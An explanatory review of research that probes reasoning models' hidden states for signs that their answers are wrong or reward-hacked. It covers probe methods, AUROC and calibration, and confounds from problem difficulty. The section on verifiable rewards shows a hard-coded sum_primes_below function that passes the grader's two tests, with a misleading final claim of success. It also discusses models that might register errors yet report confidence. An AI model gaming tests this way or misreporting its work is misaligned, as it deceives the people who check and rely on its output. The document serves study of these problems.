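# Probing reasoning models for awareness that their final answers are wrong or reward-hacked

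## Reasoning models, hidden states and what "awareness" can mean

Large language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it gives its answer. To produce each token, the model computes a set of internal numbers. A small classifier called a probe can often predict from these numbers whether the final answer is right, and sometimes whether the model has gamed the test that grades it, even when the written working mentions neither. Researchers often describe such results by saying that the model "knows" its answer is wrong. "Knows" could mean several things here, including some that are fairly unremarkable and one that is close to lying.

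### How a reasoning model arrives at an answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a family of reasoning models, which it then released to the public. A template instructed an early version, R1-Zero, to put its reasoning, called the chain of thought, between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Training rewarded correct final answers and proper use of the tags but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the responses grew much longer, the word "wait" suddenly became common in them, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that such chains of thought often contain several approaches and several intermediate answers before the final one.

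The model computes each token of its answer with the whole chain of thought as part of its input, so the chain can shape the answer, but it does not necessarily describe what shaped it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models wrote plausible rationales that omitted the feature that had driven the answer, and others in which the answer's dependence on the rationale varied with model size and task. The reward for R1-Zero does not correct for this, because it depends only on whether the answer is correct and the output is properly tagged, not on whether the chain records how the model reached the answer.

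### Hidden states and the linear probe

A language model is a stack of layers, and at every token each layer produces a vector of numbers called a hidden state, or activation. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. In a model of that size, a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens would produce 32,000 vectors, or about 131 million numbers. No one can interpret that many by eye, so a researcher picks a layer and a token position, collects the hidden states there over many problems, labels each one (for example, answer right or answer wrong) and trains a classifier to predict the label from the hidden state.

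The usual choice is a linear probe:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b shifts the total up or down. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total into a probability p. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and training had produced weights (0.8, 0.4, −1) and b = −0.2. The total is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the probe estimates a 62% chance that the answer is right. Training adjusts only w and b, and leaves the language model unchanged.

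The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along it a given state lies. Some researchers use small neural networks instead of the linear formula, but a powerful enough classifier might learn to solve the problem itself or memorise its examples, and its success would then be weak evidence about the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes Hewitt and Liang's check for memorising, which is to train the same probe on randomised labels and see how much worse it does. Linear probes tended to do much worse, as a probe that isn't memorising should, while more complex probes did not. States from a single chain of thought resemble one another, so *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits its data by question to ensure that no probe is tested on states from a chain it was trained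 on.

### What the scores mean

Most of the experiments report a probe's success as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, a probe might score six made-up answers by how likely each is to be right.

| Answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|
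| Right | 0.9 |
| Right | 0.7 |
| Right | 0.4 |
| Wrong | 0.6 |
| Wrong | 0.3 |
| Wrong | 0.2 |

Three right answers and three wrong ones make nine pairs. The right answers at 0.9 and 0.7 each score higher than all three wrong ones, which accounts for six pairs. The right answer at 0.4 scores higher than two wrong ones but lower than the one at 0.6. The right answer therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

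AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would leave it at 0.89. But classifying answers as right or wrong requires a decision threshold, the score above which an answer counts as right. With a threshold of 0.5, the halved scores would classify all six answers as wrong, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful verdicts.

Calibration is a separate property. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) calls predictions calibrated when their probabilities match how often the predicted thing happens. For example, about 80% of the answers scored at 0.8 should be right. The paper computes expected calibration error by sorting predictions into ten equal-sized bins and averaging the gap between probability and frequency. A probe that scores every right answer 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51 has a perfect AUROC but usually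 very poor calibration. If 70% of the answers on a test are right, a probe that scores them all 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

### Rewards from a program, and how to game them

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a form of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods scored a model's outputs with a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function, an ordinary program that checks the output, and subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. DeepSeek's program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and ran code solutions against a fixed set of test cases. The learning algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to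 the same prompt, reinforces those that score above the group's average and discourages those below it.

Reward hacking means earning a high score from the grader without doing the intended task. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because it had seen models exploit them. A program closes off that route and leaves another one open, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies as the remaining weakness of RLVR: a solution can pass the check without being correct, for instance where the test cases for a piece of code are thin. Suppose the task is to write a function that adds up the prime numbers below n, and the grader tries only n = 10 and n = 20. A model could submit this:

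```python
def sum_primes_below(n):
    if n == 10:
        return 17
    if n == 20:
        return 77
    return 0
```

Both tests pass, so the function earns the same reward as an honest solution, even though it is wrong for every whole number above 2 that the tests don't check. Suppose the model ends with a message that the function adds up the primes below n and that all tests pass. Only the claim about the tests is true.

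### Three claims in one word

Imagine that a probe, reading the hidden state at the end of that message, flags the solution as a hack. Someone might report that the model was aware of cheating. The word could stand for any of these claims:

1. The information can be decoded: hidden states on hacked solutions differ from those on honest ones in a way that a classifier can pick up.
2. The model uses the information: it makes a difference to what the model goes on to write or do.
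3. The model recognises its answer as wrong or gamed, and reports otherwise.

A probe by itself tests only the first. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, the philosopher Eno Agolli (2026) makes nearly the same distinctions, separating the information a system contains, the information it uses in keeping or dropping a conclusion, and the information available when it assesses itself. Much of the technical literature is looser, or at least uses a less demanding standard. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) define a model as knowing a verdict to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from a hidden state, which is a clear definition but is equivalent to decodability.

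Even when a probe can decode something from a model's hidden states, it can be unclear what the probe has detected. Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, and noted that it could be learning how hard the question is in general, which is more a fact about the question than about the model. What a probe detects also depends on its labels. The prime-number function above is correct by the grader's standard, so a correctness probe trained on the grader's labels would learn to classify it as correct. Flagging it would require a probe trained on labels for hacking.

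Probes can decode information that a model doesn't use because of how researchers build them. As Belinkov explains, they train the probe after the model, on stored hidden states, so the probe's success doesn't depend on what the model does with the information. In the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the model's task. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a recurrent network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku, and looks for several kinds of information in its hidden states, including whether each cell of the grid is correct. Linear probes could decode such information, but removing the directions they found either barely hurt the network's performance or hurt it about as much as removing random directions did.

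A model can also use information that a probe fails to read. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of 72 combinations of task and model. In five cases, a vector inside the model steered its output even though three decoding methods had failed to read the answer there. A failed probe therefore does not prove that the information is absent. To test whether a model uses information, a researcher has to change the hidden state and observe the effect on the output. Such tests sometimes give a positive result. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes work by Kumaran in which pushing the hidden states of Google's Gemma models along a direction tied to their stated confidence changed how often they declined to answer.

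The claim that a model recognises its error and reports otherwise is much stronger. It requires that the model represent the truth and that this representation help produce the false report. Information could guide a model's behaviour yet be unavailable when the model describes itself. Agolli cites an experiment by Lindsey, who planted representations of known concepts in models' internal states and then asked the models about those states. The most capable models succeeded on about 20% of trials under the most favourable conditions. If models have such unreliable access to their internal states, one could omit a flaw from its report because its representation of the flaw has no effect on the report, and it would be a mistake to call that a lie.

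Saying that a model misreports its beliefs assumes that it has beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests honesty separately from accuracy, acknowledges that this is debated and, for practical purposes, counts a model as having a belief when its answers stay consistent across related questions. That seems a reasonable working rule, but it is a test of behaviour, and a probe's AUROC cannot replace it.

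### The question before reasoning models

The idea that a model might encode the truth while stating a falsehood predates reasoning models. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues asked language models of up to 52 billion parameters for the probability that their own sampled answers were true, and found that the larger models could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones fairly well. Azaria and Mitchell fed models true and false statements on six topics, trained a classifier on the hidden states from five and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% to 83% depending on the model, while asking one of the models directly did little better than chance. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used no labels. They searched for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one, with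 neither left at a half. When they put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while their method's accuracy held at about 83%. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found the signal strongest at the tokens that spell out the answer. On trivia questions to one small model, a probe at those tokens scored an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.74 for the model's own judgement of the same answers. They also sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of error, which means that the model could produce the right answer and the probe could identify it, even though the model showed no preference for it. The same probes transferred poorly between unrelated tasks, so they had not found a general representation of truth.

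None of these models reasoned at length. Azaria and Mitchell offered an innocent explanation for much of the gap, which is that a model commits to each token as it writes. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and it may well produce a false one even if its hidden states mark the finished sentence as false. A reasoning model has thousands of tokens to correct such a mistake before it answers, so this explanation accounts for fewer of its errors.

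## Predicting whether an answer is right from hidden states

Researchers can check whether the hidden states at each intermediate answer in a chain of thought contain a correctness signal, meaning information that predicts whether the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues did this in April 2025 with six open models and found a strong signal. Since then, researchers have mostly studied what the signal consists of, particularly how much of it is just the difficulty of the problem.

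### Labelling the intermediate answers

Zhang and colleagues split each chain of thought into paragraphs at the blank lines. They then merged the paragraphs into chunks, starting a new chunk at each paragraph that contained one of seven phrases, such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check", which they took to mark a new line of reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted any answer from each chunk and marked it against the known answer. Chunks without an answer were merged with the nearest chunk that had one. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes, in separate paragraphs, that the product is 398, then "Wait, 340 plus 68 is 408", then "To verify, 240 plus 168 is 408". This chain would yield three chunks, labelled wrong, right and right.

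The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the chunk. The probe was a small neural network with 0, 16 or 32 hidden units, where 0 makes it a linear probe. From the ten settings that did best on validation data, the researchers chose the smallest network. It was linear for 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, so the signal is usually easy to extract.

Most of the intermediate answers were right. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the share was between 68% and 84% for the models whose figures the paper lists, and a probe could look accurate there by calling everything right. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues weighted the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

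L = −(1/N) Σ [wα · y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a right chunk and 0 for a wrong one, p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the chunk is right, N is the number of chunks, and w is the ratio of wrong chunks to right ones. With 800 right chunks and 200 wrong ones, w is 0.25, so at α = 1 the right chunks have the same total weight as the wrong ones. The researchers chose α by search.

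### Results by model and subject

Five of the six models came from DeepSeek's R1-Distill series, built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, and the sixth was Alibaba's QwQ-32B. (The number in a model's name is its parameter count in billions.) Besides MATH, the datasets were GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, the AIME competition, and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice questions in logical reasoning. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes had these AUROCs:

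| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes on larger models generally did better. The probe on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored above 0.9 on AIME, although that test set had only 104 chunks from 25 problems.

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH but poorly from mathematics to logic. The GSM8K probe's AUROC on KnowLogic, the logic dataset, was 0.56, little better than guessing. Some of that drop is due to the dataset, since even a probe trained on KnowLogic reached only 0.67. The logic probe did better on mathematics than the mathematics probes did on logic. If the models had a single representation of "this answer is right" that worked for every subject, these scores should be closer together. The paper's appendix has transfer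 scores for the other models, including a higher 0.73 from GSM8K to KnowLogic for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but it repeats the same baseline AUROCs for every model, so the gains and losses it lists are unreliable.

The paper's text reports expected calibration error below 0.1, but its table lists 0.14 for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME, and 0.13 for both R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME and QwQ-32B on MATH. When the researchers applied Llama-8B probes trained on other datasets to AIME, the error rose to between 0.25 and 0.31. Accuracy can also mislead. The QwQ-32B probe classified 83% of GSM8K answers correctly, but it did so by labelling nearly every answer right, so it recognised 99% of the right answers and very few of the wrong ones.

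Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict correctness before the model had written the answer. They labelled every paragraph in a chunk by whether the coming answer was right, and trained a probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B's hidden states for MATH. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway, 74% near the end and 79% at its peak. These figures are hard to interpret because about 77% of that model's chunks in the training data were right, so always predicting "right" might have done as well. That rule would score only 0.5 on AUROC, however, and the probe's AUROC also rose towards the end of the chunk. The hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about whether the answer will be right before it appears, and more when the model is about to write it.

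### Stopping early

If a probe can predict when an intermediate answer is right, it could be used to stop the model's reasoning there. Zhang and colleagues tested this with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, ending the chain at the first intermediate answer whose predicted probability of being correct exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. At 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. For a similar number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% using the probe.

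"Reasoning Models Know When They're Right" concludes that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to exploit it. Stopping a model when a probe judges its answer correct does save tokens compared with stopping after a fixed number of answers, but this is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. A probe that recognised only easy problems, with no information about whether a particular answer was right, could also beat the fixed rule by stopping early on those problems and letting the model keep working on the hard ones.

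Using a probe to repair a chain of thought has proved harder than using it to decide when to end one. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had Qwen3 models pause and write a question about their reasoning so far. A probe on the hidden states before and after the question predicted fairly well how often the model would succeed. When the probe predicted failure, another copy of the same model usually answered the question, and the first copy rewrote the doubtful step. These interventions made correct chains wrong as often as they fixed wrong ones.

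### Distilled models and models trained by reinforcement learning

DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models using only supervised fine-tuning, training existing Llama and Qwen models on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. Of the six models that Zhang and colleagues studied, only QwQ-32B had gone through reinforcement learning. A probe result on an R1-Distill model therefore can't show directly what reinforcement learning does to hidden states, even if the model's output closely resembles R1's.

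The results for QwQ-32B are also inconclusive. Its probe was more accurate than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's on KnowLogic (78% against 70%) but less accurate on AIME (82% against 91%), and the two models may differ in many ways besides the use of rewards.

Zhang and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length. The probe did much worse on the non-reasoning model, and they suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens the ability to check answers. However, the reasoning model supplied 6,259 chunks from 1,000 training problems, while the non-reasoning model supplied one short, complete response per problem. They tried to allow for this by also testing the reasoning model's probe on final answers alone, which makes the tests more alike but leaves the difference in the probes' training data. If the gap is real, it comes from imitating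 long reasoning, since no rewards were involved in training the reasoning model.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made a more direct comparison using related models with and without reinforcement learning. The models are versions of Ouro, a looped model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. One version, Ouro-RLTT, is the reasoning model Ouro-2.6B-Thinking after further reinforcement learning. Kirin trained probes on Ouro-RLTT to rank finished candidate answers by quality, then applied them unchanged to the Thinking version and the base model. Their accuracy was within about three percentage points of that of probes trained on those models, so the last round of reinforcement learning did not create what the probes detect.

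### How difficulty alone produces a high score

A small example shows how far difficulty alone, the worry that Kadavath and colleagues raised, can take a probe. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem ten times and gets it right nine times, then attempts a hard problem ten times and gets it right once. A probe can detect which problem the model is working on and nothing else. It gives every attempt at the easy problem a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one a score of 0.1. There are ten right answers and ten wrong ones, which make 100 pairs:

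| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Which scores higher | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 81 | Right answer | 81 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 | Wrong answer | 0 |

The AUROC is 90/100, or 0.9. The probe is also perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the answers it scores 0.9 are right, as are 10% of those it scores 0.1. But its scores don't show which of the ten attempts at the easy problem went wrong.

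Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18, the AUROC within problems is 0.5 because all those pairs are ties, and the AUROC between problems is 81/82, or about 0.988. The formula gives 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9, as before. With only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC can't show whether the probe has any information about the attempt itself. Showing this requires a within-problem comparison or a baseline that already includes question difficulty.

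Bulut tested how high difficulty differences between problems can push the score in practice, using 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 outputs on 91,573 problems. Bulut used the model's success on its other attempts at the same problem to predict whether each output was right. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. This predictor uses neither the question nor the chain of thought, and its AUROC was 0.873, as high as that of many published probes.

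### The first four tokens

The most clearly undermined result is from *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, November 2025). David ran Qwen3-8B once on each of 1,500 MATH problems and trained linear probes on the hidden states from the start of the reasoning. After only four tokens, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. David took this as a sign that the model assesses its chances of being right almost at once.

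Half of the problems came from the two easiest levels of MATH and half from the two hardest, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy half and 32.1% of the hard half. A score that only distinguished the easy half from the hard half would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.77. David also reported the halves separately, and the probe's AUROC was 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones. The probe therefore detected more than which half a problem came from, but difficulty still varied among the many problems within each half, and the model attempted each problem once.

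Another problem with the labels is that David capped each output at 512 tokens. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the smaller Qwen3-4B solved 96.7% of a MATH test set by majority vote, using almost 7,000 tokens on average. The cap therefore probably explains much of the low success rate on David's hard problems, and the probe may have been predicting whether the model would finish in time. Kirin found the same problem in an earlier test of the Ouro model on GSM8K, where 60.6% of the answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, but 94.2% of the answers that a program could parse were correct with a limit of 448.

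Bulut then rebuilt David's experiment using 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems, which allowed comparisons between attempts at the same problem. After four tokens, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, almost the same as David's. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, the same probe scored 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466 to 0.527. It remained at chance at every point Bulut tested up to 512 tokens. The pooled score therefore reflected differences between problems, and the probe had no measurable ability to predict which attempts at a given problem would be right.

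The reconstruction doesn't match fully. Bulut's pooled AUROC fell to about 0.55 within 32 tokens, while David's stayed around 0.8 for roughly the first hundred. The models were different, and David's token cap may also have contributed to the gap. Bulut's hidden states did contain a little information about the individual attempt. When Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe, its AUROC within problems was 0.556 at 32 tokens. A separate analysis found strong signals in three of the 22 problems. In two of those, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning.

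Bulut predicts that controlling for difficulty would also substantially lower the scores of Zhang and colleagues. That seems likely, since they pooled chunks from all problems and reported no within-problem comparison. But their scores wouldn't necessarily fall to chance. Their probe used hidden states at the end of an intermediate answer, where there is a specific result to assess, whereas four tokens into an attempt there may not be one yet. A single chain of thought in their data could also contain both right and wrong answers.

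### Two attempts at the same question

Kirin tested the stage between these extremes, when a model has begun to reason but has not stated an answer. An earlier version of the study had cut each output just before its "final answer" line. Adding the hidden states of Ouro-RLTT to length and token confidence (the probability the model had assigned to the words it wrote) improved predictions there, and on GSM8K the AUROC rose from 0.731 to 0.797. On a synthetic logic task, however, an audit found that 56% of the outputs had already stated the correct conclusion before the cut, so the probe might have been checking an answer rather than predicting one.

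Each question in the logic task gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded outputs that had already stated an answer by then. Every excerpt was the same length, so length could not help predict whether an answer was right. A probe on the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

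Kirin then generated answers to 1,164 harder questions and added six facts about each question to the baseline, including prompt length and the number of proof steps. The baseline now reached 0.681, the hidden states alone reached 0.683, and the two together reached 0.734. The hidden states therefore added 0.053 (interval −0.006 to 0.109), compared with the 0.153 they had added to token confidence alone. Much of what the probe could predict was thus also predictable from the question. It is unclear from this comparison whether the hidden states carried any further information, because the interval included zero under some ways of splitting the data and lay just above zero under others.

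The within-problem comparison was more favourable. Kirin took 73 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question, and the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of them, compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty can't explain this result, but answering too soon might. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the output than the right one. The probe's accuracy was 76% on those pairs and close to chance (52%) on the rest. The probe may therefore have detected that the model was about to answer too soon, which often leads to a wrong answer but is not the same as recognising an error. Much of this information was also available in the opening words, since a simple text classifier did about as well.

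The result has not held up clearly elsewhere. On GSM8K, the probe ranked the right answer higher in 53% of pairs, with an interval that included chance. On Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the version without the final reinforcement learning, it did so in 57% of pairs, and the interval again included chance. Ouro-RLTT scored 72% under the same procedure. This difference is weak evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens the signal, because the two models gave mixed results on different questions and the Thinking version mostly spent its opening tokens inventing further answer options, which left little reasoning for a probe to detect.

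### Failures that a model could still have avoided

The label "wrong" can apply both to problems a model can't solve however often it tries and to problems it would have solved on another attempt. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (October 2026) separates these cases experimentally. The researchers cut wrong chains of thought at various steps, had the model continue 8 or 16 times from each cut, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They considered a chain unrecoverable from a given step if the success rate was 10% or less at that step and at every later step tested.

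They applied this to Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. Slightly more than half of the wrong chains were unrecoverable from the start, which they call a capability gap. Nearly 40% became unrecoverable partway through. The rest, 5% for the smaller model and 9% for the larger, were near misses, where the model could still have reached the right answer from every step tested.

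A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. Adjusting for length, difficulty, problem source and answer form lowered this to 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger. The drop is smaller than Bulut's and suggests that a probe at the end of a chain detects something besides difficulty, though the researchers adjusted for difficulty statistically rather than comparing answers to the same problem. A classifier using only features of the written text reached 0.78 and 0.77 before adjustment.

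The probe was also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of about 0.02 or less. But at a decision threshold of 0.5, the probe for the larger model classified roughly 78% of the wrong answers as right, including 80% of the capability gaps, 81% of the chains that became unrecoverable partway and 47% of the near misses. A well-calibrated probe can miss this many errors because only about 17% of the larger model's chains were wrong, so the estimated probability of a right answer seldom fell below 0.5. A higher threshold would catch more errors but cause more false alarms.

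The probe gave the near misses the lowest scores, which is odd because the unrecoverable chains should have scored lowest if it were measuring how far a chain had gone wrong. But the order depends on the probe's training. A second probe on the same hidden states, trained partly on the success rates of the continuations, scored the near misses higher than the chains that became unrecoverable partway. The two probes differed in several other respects, so the labels may not fully explain the difference. The hidden states contain enough information to support both orderings, and neither can be taken as the model's own assessment of its work.

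For the larger model, the estimate was half a percentage point lower at the step where a chain becomes unrecoverable than at other steps in similar positions. For the smaller model, there was no detectable difference. A drop might be expected at this step if the model registers its mistake at that moment. The researchers also trained a probe to find this step in the smaller model's chains. It came within two steps in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the chain. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training scheme and by no clear margin under another.

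These negative results may be partly due to flaws in the measurements. With so few continuations from each step, the location of the fatal step is uncertain. The stored hidden states also came from slightly earlier in the text than intended, and for about half of the chains, the state recorded for the final step belonged to an earlier step. A better probe might find the point of failure in the hidden states.

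## Errors that hidden states reveal and the model's words do not

A correctness signal in the hidden states isn't evidence of concealment if the model's words contain the same information. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states with the words and drew two conclusions that go further than their experiments support. The first is that models detect their own reasoning errors while expressing confidence in the results. The second is that the internal signal is diagnostic and not causal, meaning that it tracks the quality of the reasoning but offers no way to change it.

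### Probes and stated confidence

Yuan and colleagues asked nine open models to solve problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, in numbered steps followed by an answer. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of each chain of thought to predict whether the answer was wrong, using one chain for each of 100 problems. To choose among several layers, they trained the probe on four fifths of the problems, tested it on the remaining fifth, rotated the fifths, and kept the layer with the best cross-validated score. For five models, they also tested the probe on 200 other problems.

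| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validated | AUROC, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.76 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.96 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.98 | – |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.94 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.85 |

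The paper's headline AUROC of 0.95 is for Qwen2.5-3B. On new problems, probes for the other four models scored between 0.72 and 0.85. Picking the best of several layers on only 100 problems can inflate a probe's AUROC, which may be why the score for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell so far.

The researchers compared the probe on Qwen2.5-3B with the model's verbalised confidence, a rating from 1 to 5 that they requested after each answer. The ratings contained some information, with an AUROC of 0.67, but they were too high to be of use as a warning, averaging 4.55 for wrong answers and 4.87 for right ones. In 65% of the wrong chains, the model gave a rating of at least 4 and the probe score was above 0.5.

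A model's verbalised confidence can be poor even when the model isn't concealing anything. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict its verbalised confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually about this close to perpendicular, so the model seems to make little use of the information that predicts its accuracy when it states its confidence. Miao and Ungar call this a failure to read out the signal. Using the accuracy probe to decide how to steer the verbalised confidence improved calibration by a factor of four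 to seven. However, this probe predicts the model's success rate on a question, so it doesn't show that the model had registered an error in a particular answer.

The way the researchers labelled the chains may also have inflated the probe scores. Yuan and colleagues list the same 512-token limit that cast doubt on David's labels, and the accuracies in the table are suspiciously low. The 72-billion-parameter model solved fewer problems than the smallest Qwen model, whereas its predecessor, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, scores 69% on MATH in the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024). R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 76%, compared with the 92.8% listed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The limit probably cut off some chains here too. A probe could recognise those without information about the reasoning, because a chain that stops mid-sentence has a very different last token from one that ends with an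 answer. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many chains were unfinished, but 20 training problems were enough for an AUROC of 0.956, which suggests that the right and wrong chains differed in some large and simple way.

Problem difficulty also accounts for part of the score. To control for it, Yuan and colleagues sampled five chains for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong chains for the same problem. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For Qwen2.5-3B, d was 0.55, based on the 18 problems that had both right and wrong chains. It was 0.63 for the 7B model, 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.13 for the 14B model, although the paper's text gives the range as 0.55 to 0.83. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65.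 The probe on Qwen2.5-3B therefore seems to detect something about the individual attempt, but far less than an AUROC of 0.95 suggests.

For the one reasoning model, the within-problem comparison found no significant difference. Only 14 problems had both right and wrong chains, and the right chains had slightly higher error scores on average (d = −0.30, p = 0.447). The researchers point out that with so few problems, this doesn't rule out a real signal. They also conclude that reinforcement learning "does not close the diagnostic-causal gap", but this model can't support that conclusion because DeepSeek distilled it from R1 without reinforcement learning, and the paper reports no interventions on it.

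### The concealment gap

An error could be absent from a model's confidence rating but still visible in its reasoning. To test for this, Yuan and colleagues trained a second classifier on the text of the first reasoning step and subtracted its AUROC from that of a probe on the hidden state at the same point:

concealment gap = AUROC(hidden state) − AUROC(text) = 0.787 − 0.590 = 0.197

They interpret the gap as information that the model has but leaves out of its text. But the text classifier only counts words, giving more weight to those that are rare in other chains. It ignores word order and can't check a calculation, which matters in one of the paper's own examples. A farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the problem asks for a week's total. Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculates 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7 and rates its confidence at 5 out of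 5. The probe gives the chain an error score of 0.932. The paper presents this as an error without surface cues, but a reader can see it by comparing the second step with the problem.

Kirin tested how much a better text classifier could detect in the 48-token excerpts from the logic task. A word-counting classifier scored 0.641 and the probe on hidden states scored 0.758, a concealment gap of about 0.12. A language model fine-tuned to read the same text scored 0.770, which closed the gap. However, another fine-tuned model scored only 0.552, and the better one's score fell to 0.523 when Kirin changed which of a model's stated answers counted as final. The size of a concealment gap therefore depends heavily on the text classifier, and a large gap may only mean that the classifier is weak.

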